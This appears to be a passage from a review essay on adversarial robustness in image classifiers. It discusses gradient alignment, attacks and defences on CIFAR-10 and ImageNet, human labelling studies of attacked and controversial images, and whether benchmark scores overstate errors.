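Srinivas and colleagues propose that robust training makes a classifier much less sensitive to changes off the manifold than to changes along it. They prove that this is equivalent to having gradients that lie close to the manifold. The core of the proof is short. For a small random alteration $u$ with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction, the change in the score is approximately $\nabla f\cdot u$, and its average square is $\sigma^2\|\nabla f\|^2$. If only the off-manifold part of $u$ remains, the average square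 is $\sigma^2\|\nabla_{\text{off}} f\|^2$. The two ways of measuring therefore give the same ratio:

$$\frac{\text{average squared response to off-manifold noise}}{\text{average squared response to all noise}} \;\approx\; \frac{\|\nabla_{\text{off}} f\|^2}{\|\nabla f\|^2}$$

If the ratio is 0.01, only 1% of the gradient's squared length comes from its off-manifold component, so a small step along the gradient changes the photograph mostly in ways that real photographs differ from one another.

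Srinivas and colleagues argue that robust training lowers the ratio of off-manifold to on-manifold sensitivity, even though it penalises sensitivity in every direction alike, because a classifier needs only the on-manifold kind. Changes along the manifold of natural images can turn a cat into a dog, so the classifier has to respond to some of them. It gains nothing from responding to changes that never occur in photographs, so training can remove those responses without reducing accuracy.

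They tested this on CIFAR-10 with several kinds of robust training, using an autoencoder (a network that compresses and rebuilds images) to estimate which directions lie along the manifold. Without robust training, networks reacted more strongly to off-manifold noise than to changes along the manifold. As training put more weight on robustness, the reaction to off-manifold noise shrank steadily, while the reaction to changes along the manifold stayed roughly constant. Past a certain point both shrank, and accuracy fell steeply. An excessively robust network fails to respond to changes that matter, which is also how invariance-based adversarial examples arise.

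To measure alignment without judging it by eye, Srinivas and colleagues compared each classifier's gradients with those of a diffusion model, which point towards more plausible images. The similarity rose with robustness, peaked at an intermediate level and then declined. Because they used an automatic measure of visual similarity, this is evidence of resemblance to a generative model and only indirect evidence about people. They also acknowledge that they have no rigorous proof that robust training produces off-manifold robustness.

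The geometric account of Srinivas and colleagues explains why robust training removes reactions to noise that no photograph contains, while the toy model explains why the training also removes reactions to faint patterns that photographs do contain and that predict the class. The geometric account does not explain this second effect. The toy model's weak features vary with the label in real examples, so they are part of the signal by the definitions of Srinivas and colleagues, and the best possible classifier has gradients along them. Those gradients would count as aligned under the geometric account, even though a person would see 10,000 tiny changes.

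Other suggestions are less developed. *MAGIC* (2022), a paper on image synthesis, mentions a view that adversarial training makes a classifier invertible, so that its internal features hold enough information to rebuild an image. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* cites a 2021 result by Srinivas and Fleuret that an ordinary classifier's gradients can change arbitrarily without affecting its loss or accuracy. For example, adding the same function of the image to every class score changes the gradient of each score but not the probabilities, because softmax cancels the addition. But the addition also cancels out of the loss gradient, which PGD follows, so this kind of change can't explain why attacks on ordinary models look noisy.

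Recent work has mostly applied the geometric account. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026), for example, uses robust networks to find visible changes that would alter a classifier's answer, and cites off-manifold robustness as the reason those changes look meaningful.

### Whether aligned gradients make a model robust

If robust training produces aligned gradients, perhaps aligned gradients also produce robustness. Ganz and colleagues tested this by training classifiers for alignment directly, without showing them any attacked images. They added a term to the loss:

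$$L_{\text{total}} = L + \lambda\sum_{t}\Big(1-\cos\big(\nabla_x z_t,\; g_t\big)\Big)$$

Here $z_t$ is the score of class $t$, $g_t$ is a direction that should make the image look more like class $t$, and $\lambda$ weights the new term. The term is zero when the gradient points along $g_t$. In the simplest versions, $g_t$ points from the image towards the average image of the class or towards one arbitrary example. The most effective version gets $g_t$ from a diffusion model.

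On CIFAR-10, with an L2 budget of 0.5, AutoAttack gave these results for one type of network:

| Training | Accuracy on unaltered images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.6% | 0.0% |
| Aligned to the average picture of each class | 81.4% | 47.3% |
| Aligned to a diffusion model | 78.6% | 55.4% |
| Adversarial, L2 | 86.8% | 60.8% |

A larger $\lambda$ gave both clearer pictures and higher robust accuracy. At twice the budget, the network aligned to a diffusion model had 30.4% robust accuracy, against 18.8% for the adversarially trained one. This is good evidence that training for alignment can cause robustness, but not every model with aligned gradients is robust. *On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients* (2020) found readable gradients in networks that were trained against very small budgets and were not highly robust.

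*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) describes a classifier that receives each image at several resolutions at once, with added noise and jitter. It combines predictions from many of its layers using a voting rule that stops any single layer from deciding the result. The paper reports that attacks on this classifier produce recognisable features of the target class, and proposes that a model whose attacks typically look meaningful to people will also be robust. Without adversarial training, the best version reached about 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at 8/255, close to the best published models, and about 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes.

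In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) trained the defence with its published code and attacked it again. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 62% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100. Stronger attacks designed for this defence lowered the figures to 11% and 14%. These are the corrected figures, because an error in the first version of the report had allowed perturbations beyond the limit. The voting rule and the random noise had made the gradients unreliable for an attacker, so Zhang and colleagues computed their attack on a copy that used plain averaging instead of the vote, and averaged the gradients over many random runs. They tested only 100 images, but the drop is far too large to be chance.

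Some of the successful perturbations were readable, including one that turned a cat into a dog, but others were not. A model can have readable gradients and still change its answer after a small perturbation, because alignment describes the gradient's direction, while robustness depends on how close the nearest differently classified image is in any direction. The classifiers that Ganz and colleagues trained have no random inputs or voting rule, so this failure of AutoAttack doesn't apply to them.

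### What the budget adds

Even with aligned gradients, an attack needs a large enough budget to change what a picture shows. Tsipras and colleagues trained one of their robust networks with an L2 budget of 1, which is less than one grey level per pixel value when spread evenly over a 224 × 224 image. An attack within that limit may start to darken a few pixels where a beak would go, but nobody would notice. With a budget of 40, the attack can move forty times as far in similar directions. PGD also recomputes the gradient after every step, so once the early steps have produced a faint outline, later ones can strengthen it and add detail around it.

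When Tsipras and colleagues blended an original image with the result of a large attack, the intermediate images looked like a gradual, plausible transition from one class to the other. The human label and the classifier's answer need not change at the same point in this transition. If the classifier's answer changes while people still see the original class, the result is a sensitivity-based adversarial example, even though the model is robust and its gradients are readable.

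A large budget also lets an attack change an image well beyond the point where the predicted label changes. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) notes that when robust networks classify CIFAR-10 test images correctly, they assign the correct class a probability of only 60–70%, while ordinary networks often assign 95% or more. A targeted attack that raises a robust network's probability for "bird" to 90% has therefore made the image more bird-like, as measured by the network's output, than most real photographs of birds.

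An attack needs aligned gradients as well as a large budget to draw a recognisable object. When Tsipras and colleagues attacked ordinary networks with the same budgets they used on robust ones, they got stronger noise.

### What the form of the attack allows

The form of an attack also influences what it draws. Fort and Lakshminarayanan built attacks as a sum of layers at different resolutions, from coarse blocks to single pixels. These attacks produced recognisable pictures even against ordinary pretrained classifiers, so a recognisable picture does not prove that a model is robust. A likely reason is that coarse layers favour broad, consistent changes over pixel noise. In a 32 × 32 image, one block of a 4 × 4 layer covers 64 pixels, and its gradient is the sum of their 64 gradients. If those gradients are equal in size, the sum is 64 times as large as one of them when they all have the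 same sign, but only about 8 times as large when their signs are random.

Warps and fog restrict the attack much more. A pixel attack can set each value separately, so within its budget it can paint whatever shape raises the score of the target class. A warp or fog attack controls only a list of settings $\varphi$, such as displacements or the density of the fog at certain points. The chain rule turns the pixel gradient into a gradient for those settings:

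$$\nabla_\varphi L = J^{\top}\,\nabla_x L$$

The matrix $J$ records how much each pixel value changes when each setting changes. With 100 settings, the attack can move the image in at most 100 independent directions at any point, out of 150,528 for a full-size photograph. Multiplying by $J^{\top}$ discards the part of the pixel gradient that lies outside those directions.

Suppose that following the gradient of a robust model would add black stripes to a white horse, turning it into a zebra. Fog can only make parts of the picture paler, and it varies gradually, so no setting produces a sharp black stripe. A warp only moves colours that are already there, so an evenly white flank stays white however much it is stretched. The attack will still find the permitted change that raises the loss most, but that change may look nothing like a stripe.

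These limits rule out painting new objects, but the true label can still change. A warp can change a class that depends on outline, for instance by closing the open top of a handwritten 4 to make a 9. Dense fog can hide the horse completely.

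## Whether people relabel attacked images as the model does

Most of the evidence that attacks on robust models produce recognisable objects comes from researchers looking at their own pictures. They know which class each attack targeted, and it's easier to find a frog in a picture when you expect one. A fairer test is to show the pictures to people who don't know the target class and ask them what they see.

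### Attacks on robust models

Gaziv and colleagues ran such a test with nine broad groups of ImageNet classes: dog, cat, frog, turtle, bird, primate, fish, crab and insect. They used PGD to attack photographs from these groups through four versions of ResNet-50, one trained ordinarily and three trained adversarially with L2 budgets of 1, 3 and 10. Each photograph received one untargeted attack and eight targeted ones, one for each of the other groups. They repeated the attacks at a range of budgets and concentrated on those up to 30.

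The viewers were 119 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each picture appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a blank grey screen. Nine labelled buttons then appeared in random positions, and the viewer chose the one that best described the picture, with no time limit. Sessions also included blue circles and triangles, which a viewer who was paying attention would probably label correctly. Gaziv and colleagues used these trials to estimate how often each viewer answered at random, and corrected the results for it.

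When the network trained at a budget of 3 was attacked with untargeted changes at a budget of 30, about 90% of viewers' answers no longer named the original class. Attacks on the ordinary network, using the same photographs and budgets, had almost no effect on people's answers.

Viewers had no button for "nothing clear", so the 90% figure for untargeted attacks fits ambiguous images about as well as images that look like other animals. If the attacks had destroyed the animal and people had guessed evenly among the nine buttons, they would have missed the original class eight times in nine, or 89% of the time.

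The targeted attacks are better evidence, because guessing would produce the intended class only 11% of the time. At a budget of 30, people chose it 60% of the time. If everyone who failed to see the target guessed evenly among the nine buttons, then about 55% of all answers came from people who saw it and 5% were lucky guesses.

Some of the 60% may still come from educated guesses like those Dujmović and colleagues found with meaningless patterns. A greenish smear, for example, could lead someone to press "frog". Gaziv and colleagues also tried other starting pictures. The target rate was 51% for pictures of the same animals from a different source, 55% for arbitrary pictures from the internet and social media, and 70% for random noise. Noise gave the highest rate, although they say it often failed to produce convincing pictures for some target classes. People can evidently choose the target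 class even when the picture doesn't look convincingly like that animal. The rate may also be high because noise has no original object to compete with the new one.

Altering a photograph by the full budget of 30 is not enough on its own to change people's answers. When Gaziv and colleagues moved each photograph towards a randomly chosen photograph of the target class, stopping at the same budget, people gave the target answer no more often than they did for unaltered photographs. The effect of attacks also depended on how robustly the network was trained. Attacks on the network trained at 1 affected people less than attacks on the one trained at 3, and attacks on the network trained at 10 needed a larger budget to cause the same disruption. The gradient alignment that Srinivas and colleagues measured likewise peaked at an intermediate level of robustness.

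In follow-up experiments, Gaziv and colleagues varied the viewing time from 100 to 800 milliseconds, and the disruption hardly changed. If people had made errors because they saw the pictures too briefly, longer viewing should have reduced them. But even 800 milliseconds is too short to study a picture, so the experiments don't establish what people would say if they had more time.

The published percentages are shares of answers, so they don't show how many images people would relabel. A target rate of 60% could mean that everyone saw the target in 60% of the images and nobody saw it in the rest, or that 60% of viewers saw it in every image. If a human label requires 70% agreement, the target would be the label of 60% of the images in the first case and of none in the second. Gaziv and colleagues guaranteed only two viewers per image, and they did not establish which changes all people would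 see and which depend on the individual.

### How far people lag behind the model

The attack uses the gradients of the network it targets, and nobody can compute such gradients for a human brain. Gaziv and colleagues therefore compared people with a sister network, which had the same design and kind of training but started from different random parameters. Both the people and the sister network were thus tested on attacks optimised for a different system.

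People typically needed a perturbation about twice as large as the sister network did to stop choosing the original class equally often. For example, if the sister network did so on half of the images at a budget of 10, people would do so about half the time at a budget of 20. On many images made with budgets in between, the network has changed its answer but people still see the original animal. The network is wrong about these images, which are sensitivity-based adversarial examples. At larger budgets, people share more of the network's changes.

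The attacked network's answer is usually easier to change than its sister network's, because the attack was computed for the attacked network. The range of budgets that change its answer but not people's should therefore be at least as wide as the sister network's. The strong effects on people also came at budgets well above the 3 used in training, so they don't show that attacks within the training budget change the human label.

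Gaziv and colleagues also designed attacks that aimed at two classes at once, such as a frog and a bird. People could press only one button, so a perfect attack would have split their answers evenly between the two. The results fell short of that, but the attacks often combined recognisable features of both animals rather than just placing them side by side. Such a picture may have no human label under a strict agreement rule.

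### Attacks on ordinary models

Two earlier experiments seem to contradict the finding that attacks on ordinary models have almost no effect on people. Elsayed and colleagues designed their attacks to carry over to human vision as well as possible. They attacked ten networks at once, because an attack that fools several networks is more likely to fool another. They also gave each network a first layer that blurs the image the way human peripheral vision does.

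In the laboratory, 38 people chose between two classes in each session: cat or dog, spider or snake, or broccoli or cabbage. Each picture appeared for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by ten flashes of a high-contrast random pattern. The L-infinity budget was 32/255, which made the changes visible on the screen.

Any visible noise might cause errors at such speed, so Elsayed and colleagues made control images by flipping each perturbation upside down before adding it. The flipped perturbation is just as strong but no longer lines up with the picture. It changed the answers of two networks that were not among the original ten on fewer than 1.5% of images. People made more errors with the real attacks than with the flipped ones.

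*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023) reports an experiment with the same budget, class pairs and number of participants, so the data are probably the same rather than from a replication. It gives a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 9 percentage points for the increase in errors over the flipped control.

People could still be making more errors on attacked images only because the attack hid useful parts of the picture. Elsayed and colleagues therefore ran trials in which both available answers were wrong. For example, someone might see an airplane, altered so that models would classify it as a dog, and have to choose between cat and dog. People chose the attack's target more than half the time for all three pairs of classes, so the perturbation also moved their answers towards the target class.

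But a person who answers "dog" because "airplane" isn't available has not mistaken an airplane for a dog. In a later version of the cat-and-dog task, viewers with unlimited time made errors on 13.5% of the attacked images and 8.9% of the controls. They therefore still usually saw the original animal, and the paper acknowledges that part of the difference may come from perturbations covering up important details.

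*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* also describes experiments with weaker attacks, from 2/255 to 16/255, and no time limit. Each of the three main experiments had nearly 400 participants, who saw two altered copies of the same photograph and picked the one that looked more like a given class. In one version, an attack might have pushed one copy of a photo of an omelette towards "cat" and the other towards a different class, and participants might be asked which copy looked more like a cat.

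At a budget of 2/255, people's choices followed the attack 52% of the time, when chance was 50%. A network that wasn't used to make the images followed it 85.3% of the time. The effect on people grew with the budget, and with so many participants it was statistically reliable even at 2/255. People also chose differently between the same two copies when the question changed, so they weren't just picking the less distorted picture.

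A person can pick the more cat-like of two omelette images and still see both as omelettes. People made relatively few errors when the researchers asked them to classify single altered images, even at 16/255. The original labels remained valid, so a network that changed its answer on such an image was wrong.

These attacks were not especially small. Changing every value of a 224 × 224 image by 16/255 produces an alteration with an L2 length of about 24, and changing every value by 32/255 produces one of about 49. Gaziv and colleagues got their large effects at 30. This comparison is rough because the image sizes and tasks differed, but their own test of an ordinary and a robust network at the same L2 budgets also suggests that the source of an attack's gradients matters more than how far the pixels move.

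The weak effects therefore show only that people resist perturbations computed from ordinary networks. The attacks through robust networks are direct evidence that people don't resist every perturbation of the same size.

Attacks made with different ordinary networks also affect people differently. The same paper compared a convolutional network, which applies small filters across the image, with a self-attention network, which can relate distant parts of the image directly. People more often chose the self-attention network's attacked copy when asked which of two looked more like the target. Its perturbations followed the edges in the photograph more closely, and people's choices correlated with the strength of those edges, so even a subtle attack influences people more when it alters contours.

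### Images on which two models disagree

An attack on one model shows how people respond where that model's gradients lead, and says little about the rest of the space of images. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, proposed searching for disagreement instead. A controversial stimulus is an image to which two models give clearly different answers. For models $A$ and $B$ and two classes $a$ and $b$, their search looks for an image $x$ with a high value of

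$$c(x) = \min\{p_A(a\mid x),\; 1-p_A(b\mid x),\; p_B(b\mid x),\; 1-p_B(a\mid x)\}$$

The score is the smallest of four numbers, so it is high only when model $A$ detects class $a$ and not $b$, and model $B$ detects $b$ and not $a$. The search starts from random noise and follows the gradient of the score.

This design needs no true label, so it doesn't matter how far the image has moved from its starting point. The two models disagree about the image, so people's answers must conflict with at least one of them.

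Golan and colleagues tested nine models of handwritten digits. They showed 30 people 720 controversial images and 100 ordinary digits. Viewers rated the probability that each of the ten digits was present. They could rate all ten at zero, so nobody had to name a digit in a meaningless pattern.

When two ordinary classifiers disagreed about an image, people usually couldn't recognise any digit in it. When one of the two had been adversarially trained with an L2 budget, traces of digits appeared, and people tended to give them the same label as the robust model. When the robust model disagreed with a generative model, which learns what the images in each class look like and not just how to tell the classes apart, the image almost always showed the digit that the generative model predicted, though no model fully explained people's answers.

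Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, compared four robust ImageNet classifiers, two convolutional (ResNet-101 and ConvNeXt-L) and two that use self-attention (ViT-B and Swin-L). All four were adversarially trained with an L-infinity budget of 4/255, and their robust accuracy under AutoAttack ranged from 42.2% to 62.3%.

In earlier work, controversial images for two robust models often looked like nothing to people when the search changed pixels directly. Reznik and colleagues therefore searched the inputs of BigGAN, the image generator, so that every candidate would contain something like an object. With $x$ now standing for the generator's picture, the search minimised

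$$-\log p_A(a\mid x) - \log p_B(b\mid x)$$

This quantity is close to zero only when each model gives the class assigned to it a probability close to 1. An evolutionary algorithm searched for up to 500 rounds. In each round it tried 22 candidate inputs, scored the resulting pictures and moved its next guesses towards the better ones. Because the search used no gradients, it was not affected by unreliable gradients like those that protected the "ensemble everything everywhere" defence.

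The experiment used eight classes, including golden retriever, lion, race car and garbage truck. The four models form six pairs, and the two models in a pair can be assigned different classes in 56 ways. Three pictures for each combination gave 1,008 pictures in total. Sixty people judged them online with no time limit, and each picture was judged by ten people. They saw only the two labels on which the models disagreed, and said whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing.

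| Models and images compared | How often the model's answer matched a person's |
|---|---|
| Each of the four models, on images that set it against another | 48.6–51.3% |
| Each of the four models, on images made with two of the other three | 64.6–72.0% |
| 17 further robust models, on all images | 60.7–73.2%, with a mean of 67.3% |

People agreed with one another much more than with the models. On the images in the first row, a person's answer matched the majority answer of the other nine viewers 85.0–86.8% of the time. The models' low scores therefore can't be explained by images that nobody could recognize.

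### What chance agreement means

The figures in the first row are partly a result of the design. Two models give opposite answers for each picture, so a viewer who must choose between those answers agrees with exactly one model. The average over the four models must therefore be about 50%, whatever people see. The four published figures (51.3%, 50.8%, 49.3% and 48.6%) average 50.0%.

The design did not force each model to score 50%. A model that shared people's categories would have won its contests, and the other models would have lost theirs. Reznik and colleagues checked this with a simulation:

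1. Take one of the four models and treat its preferences as those of the average person.
2. Add enough random variation to make the simulated people disagree with one another as much as the real participants did.
3. Draw ten simulated answers for each picture, and score all four models again.

The chosen model now matched the simulated people 85.5–87.9% of the time, depending on which of the four models was chosen. By the same calculation as before, the other three would have to average about 38%. Real people's answers, however, did not significantly favor either model in any of the six pairings.

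The experiment therefore shows that none of these four models closely matches human judgement. The models may still predict what people see better than chance, because even four good models would average 50% on pictures chosen to make them contradict each other. The same caveat applies to the pictures on which all ten viewers agreed, where the models scored between 45.3% and 54.5%. But those pictures do show that a robust model can strongly favour one class when every viewer chooses the other.

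The 17 further models are a better test of general agreement between models and people, because they weren't used to make or select the pictures and could all have scored well. On average, a model matched an individual participant 67.3% of the time, while two participants matched each other 81.3% of the time. Chance is 50%, so agreement between models and people was a little over half as far above chance as agreement between people. Two of these models matched each other 67.2% of the time on average, about as often as they matched people.

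These are difficult pictures, selected because robust models disagree about them. Agreement on ordinary photographs would be much higher. The comparison with people is still fair in one important respect, because the search did not target the participants or the 17 models.

Across the 17 models, agreement with people did not correlate significantly with robust accuracy, model size or accuracy on unaltered images (rank correlations ranged from −0.31 to 0.15). With so few models, a correlation would have to reach about 0.5 to be significant, even without correction for multiple tests, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate relationship. Still, the results give a reason not to treat a model's rank on the robustness leaderboard as a measure of its agreement with people.

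### How both results can be true

In a hypothetical series of pictures running from a cat at 0 to a dog at 1, people switch their label from "cat" to "dog" at 0.5, robust model $A$ at 0.3, and robust model $B$ at 0.6. A large attack on $A$ reaches 0.9, where people and both models label the picture "dog". A small attack stops at 0.4, where $A$ labels it "dog" but people still label it "cat".

A search for pictures that $A$ calls a dog and $B$ calls a cat can only return pictures between 0.3 and 0.6. People agree with $B$ up to 0.5 and with $A$ after that. The models are the same in both tests, but the large attack samples pictures far beyond all three boundaries, while the search samples only the gap between the two models' boundaries.

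The disagreement can extend well beyond the half-finished dogs in the example. For the most controversial pictures from each search, the models gave their own class a mean probability of 0.99, counting only the two competing classes. An image has thousands of dimensions, so two models that agree along an attack's path can disagree confidently elsewhere.

Adversarial training doesn't prevent this, because it directly teaches a network where categories should end only within a small distance of each training photograph, and a generator's picture may not be near any of them. The training also doesn't guarantee that people will relabel an image as the model does when the attack is ten times the size allowed in training. Experiments have found that people often do for particular networks, but this needs checking for others.

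Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, tested agreement in the opposite direction. A model metamer is an artificial image that a network treats as nearly identical to a given photograph. To make one, they started with random noise and changed its pixels until the network's activity at a chosen stage matched its activity for the photograph. The network then gave both images the same class. If people ignored the same differences as the network, they would recognise the photograph's class in the metamer too.

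About 20 people in each experiment sorted the metamers into 16 categories. For ordinary networks, metamers from the last stages often looked like noise, and people's answers were close to chance. Adversarial training made metamers more recognisable in every network tested, while training on random perturbations of the same size did not. But even for robust networks, people recognised late-stage metamers less well than natural photographs. A robust network can therefore respond to many of the changes that people notice in an attacked image and still be insensitive to others that matter to them.

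As in the experiment with controversial pictures, more robust models didn't reliably agree better with people. Across 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation between robustness and the recognisability of metamers was 0.31 and not statistically significant. Feather and colleagues also compared two equally robust modified versions of AlexNet, an older image classifier, and found that people recognised the metamers of one much more easily than those of the other.

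Much of the mismatch with people seems specific to each network. When people couldn't recognise a network's metamers, other networks usually couldn't either. Likewise, models that weren't used to make a controversial picture usually agreed with people about it, so the model that people contradicted often differed from other models too.

People may have visual quirks of their own that these experiments can't reveal. Finding them would require a search aimed at one person's visual system, and nobody has enough access to that system to run one. Feather and colleagues doubt that such quirks are unavoidable, since changes in training and design reduced them in neural networks.

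Reznik and colleagues cite experiments from 2025 and 2026 in which images optimised through networks changed activity in the visual cortex of non-human primates, with stronger control when the networks were adversarially trained. These results support the idea that robust networks share some of the sensitivities of biological vision. They don't establish how often people would relabel an attacked image, because a change in neural activity doesn't tell us what label a viewer would give.

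The type of robust training may also explain part of the difference between the two main experiments. Gaziv and colleagues got their strong effects mainly with networks trained against L2 attacks, and found that targeted attacks made with L-infinity-trained networks influenced people significantly less. All four networks that Reznik and colleagues set against each other had L-infinity training, and they leave open whether their results extend to other kinds of training. Running the same search on the L2-trained networks would show how much of the disagreement with people comes from the kind of training.

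## Label changes inside the standard CIFAR-10 benchmark

Gaziv and colleagues got people to change the labels they gave photographs by using perturbation budgets about ten times the one used in training. Public leaderboards do not test models with budgets that large. The standard CIFAR-10 test lets an attack change each pixel value by at most 8/255, and researchers have long assumed that limit is too small to change what a picture shows.

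Bartoldson and colleagues tested this belief on their own record-setting model. Under AutoAttack, the model predicted the original label for 7,371 of the 10,000 test images, a robust accuracy of 73.71%. The team saved and examined the attacked versions of the other 2,629 images. The model also misclassified about 632 of these images when they were unaltered, so the attack caused the remaining 1,997 or so failures.

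### How the raters judged the images

Three members of the research team labelled the attacked images at home or in their offices over several days, so brief viewing can't explain their errors, though it can explain errors in some of the experiments by Elsayed and colleagues. For each image, a rater chose one of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and marked the answer as low or higher confidence. The raters also labelled the unaltered versions, but GPT-4 labelled only the attacked images, using a written prompt that listed the same ten classes.

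The team counted an image as valid if two of the four labellers gave it the original label, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this rule, 1,902 images were valid and 727 were invalid.

The rule is meant to keep a single lucky guess from making an image valid, but two lucky guesses are enough. If all four labellers guessed evenly and independently among ten classes, with low confidence, an image would pass about 5% of the time. If they instead guessed evenly between "cat" and "dog" for an image that showed a cat before the attack, it would pass 69% of the time. So the valid images probably include many that could as easily be one animal as another. Adding GPT-4's answers also makes images more likely to pass, because an extra labeller can supply a missing vote for the original label but can't cancel one.

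The wording of the task may also have reduced the number of invalid images. The web page told raters that the images had been perturbed and asked them to deduce the label, rather than to say what the picture showed. A rater who saw a dog with an oddly long neck might have worked out that the image originally showed a horse. In a preliminary trial on some of the images, Bartoldson and colleagues found that GPT-4 did about 5% better when the prompt mentioned possible attacks, which suggests that such a warning can help a labeller recover the original class.

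### Deceptive and ambiguous images

Of the 727 invalid images, 39%, or about 284, were deceptive, meaning that the model and most of the people gave the same wrong answer. In the published examples, a cat has become a bird, a bird has become a deer and a horse has become a dog. The original pictures are easy to recognise and have none of the new animal's features. The attack produced those features by altering edges, textures and colours within the 8/255 limit.

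The other 443 or so invalid images are ambiguous. The original object has become hard to make out, and people didn't settle on the model's answer either. In a comment after the study, one person described parts of the object as blurred into the background.

The figure of 284 leaves out some label changes that raters shared with the model, because a picture still counts as valid if two raters agree with the model and the third confidently gives the original label.

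### Invalid images and human errors

The 727 invalid images make up 7.3% of the 10,000 test images. Bartoldson and colleagues also report an average human accuracy of 90.46%, which implies an error rate of about 9.5%. That error rate is an average over individual labellers, whereas images were judged invalid by pooling the answers of four labellers. The two rates are easy to confuse, and are confused in an appendix to the paper, which gives the share of invalid images as 10%.

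To get the human accuracy, the team credited people with all 7,371 images that the model had classified correctly, and added the average number of the other 2,629 that a person got right:

$$\frac{7{,}371 + 1{,}675}{10{,}000} \approx 90.46\%$$

The average person therefore gave the original label on about 64% of the images that had defeated the model. The paper repeats the calculation without the invalid images and gets 96.46%. From these two percentages one can work out where the average person's mistakes fell (the counts of right and wrong answers below are arithmetic from the published figures):

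| Attacked images that the model got wrong | Number | Average person right | Average person wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 1,902 | 1,574 | 328 |
| Invalid | 727 | 101 | 626 |
| All | 2,629 | 1,675 | 954 |

About a third of the mistakes were on images that the team counted as valid. People gave the invalid images their original label 14% of the time, slightly above the 10% expected from guessing.

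The attack didn't cause all 954 mistakes, because people also misread some of the unaltered versions. Their average accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked images. If that means 25 percentage points, they got about 89% of the unaltered versions right and would have made roughly 300 mistakes without the attack. In that case, the attack added about 650 mistakes, or 6.6% of the test set. Some of the 727 invalid images may also have been hard to recognise before the attack, since the team applied its rule only to the attacked versions.

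The estimate of 90.5% average human accuracy assumes that people would label the other 7,371 images correctly, but nobody in the study labelled them. If people disagreed with the original label on only 2% of these images, the average would drop to 89.0%. As Bartoldson and colleagues acknowledge, the estimate also favours people because AutoAttack computed the alterations to fool the model, not people.

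### The ceiling that the scaling law predicts

The human study was a response to an odd result. Bartoldson and colleagues had trained over 200 robust models of different sizes, on different amounts of artificial training data, and fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's loss under attack from those quantities. With $N$ for the number of parameters and $D$ for the number of training images, and assuming artificial images as good as real ones, it reads

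$$L = \frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}} + \frac{9.89}{D^{0.23}} + 0.48$$

Larger models and more data shrink the first two terms towards zero, but the loss never falls below 0.48. To turn a loss into an accuracy, the team fitted a straight line to the results of its trained models:

$$\text{accuracy} \approx 1.2575 - 0.7496\,L$$

A loss of 0.48 gives an accuracy of about 90%, and by this law scaling cannot raise robust accuracy above that. The human study produced a similar figure, 90.46%, by a different method. Bartoldson and colleagues take the agreement as a sign that the ceiling is real and that invalid images explain it.

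The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The team also fitted a second version of the law, which has a minimum loss of 0.52, and the same straight line converts that loss to an accuracy of 87%. The line has to be extended well beyond the data, since a model with 74% accuracy has a loss of about 0.69. It can't hold all the way down to a loss of zero, where it would predict an accuracy of 126%. The line was also fitted to results from a PGD attack that tends to give accuracies about one percentage point higher than AutoAttack does.

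The ceiling and the human figure would measure different things even if they matched exactly. The ceiling is for a future model facing attacks computed against that model, while the human figure comes from people looking at attacks on a current one. Attacks on a better model might have to change the object in the image more often, which would raise the share of invalid images as models improved. Still, because some images are invalid, a classifier that agreed with people on every attacked image could not score 100%.

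This ceiling does not limit current models. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance with existing methods would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, several hundred million times as many as they used for their best model.

### Rescoring the model

Bartoldson and colleagues propose having people identify the invalid images and excluding those images from the benchmark. For their own model, this removes 727 failures and no successes. The benchmark could also credit the model for the deceptive images, because most people gave the same answer as the model.

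| Treatment of the invalid images | Counted as correct | Images scored | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the original labels | 7,371 | 10,000 | 73.71% |
| Leave out all 727 | 7,371 | 9,273 | 79.49% |
| Count 284 deceptive images as correct, leave out 443 ambiguous ones | 7,655 | 9,557 | about 80.1% |

The first two scores are in the paper, and the last is calculated from its counts. Most of the gain comes from dropping images. Counting the deceptive images as correct adds only about 0.6 points, so whether the model was right about them has little effect on the total.

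Most of the model's failures still count as errors under any of these treatments. On the 1,902 valid images, the average person still gave the original label 83% of the time, while the model never did. Under the team's rule, label changes account for at most 28% of the model's apparent errors, and the rest are mostly ordinary errors.

The rescoring can only raise the score, because the raters looked only at failures. AutoAttack doesn't search for alterations that change what people see while the model's answer stays the same, so none of the three rows in the table counts errors of excessive invariance. If such an alteration existed within the budget for 3% of the model's 7,371 successes, or 221 images, counting those as errors would lower the score from 80.1% to 77.8%. The true share is unknown, and measuring it would require a different attack and more labelling.

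A test set cleaned for one model also can't be reused as is for others, because AutoAttack computes a new alteration for each model, and whether an image becomes invalid depends on the alteration. A photograph of a horse may look like a dog after an attack on one network, but like a noisy horse after an attack on another. Leaving out the same 727 photographs for every model would remove some valid tests and keep some invalid ones.

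The gaps on the leaderboard are small. In an April 2026 copy of the CIFAR-10 table, RobustBench still ranks Bartoldson and colleagues' model first at 73.71%, with other entries from 2023 and 2024 at 71.59%, 71.07% and 70.69%. Leaving out the invalid images changed the top model's score by 5.8 points, nearly twice the gap between the highest and lowest of these four scores. If the share of invalid images differs by a few points between models, correcting for it could change their order.

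Which model ranks first depends on the attack used. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), which compares 186 robust models with ordinary ones, lists MeanSparse as the most robust model on this test, with 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack. MeanSparse is Bartoldson and colleagues' network with a component added after training. RobustBench ranks it second because a stronger attack, which replaces the component's gradient with an approximation, reduces its accuracy to 73.10%. In both rankings, the top model two years after the human study was still the network used in that study or a close relative of it.

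### How far the result carries

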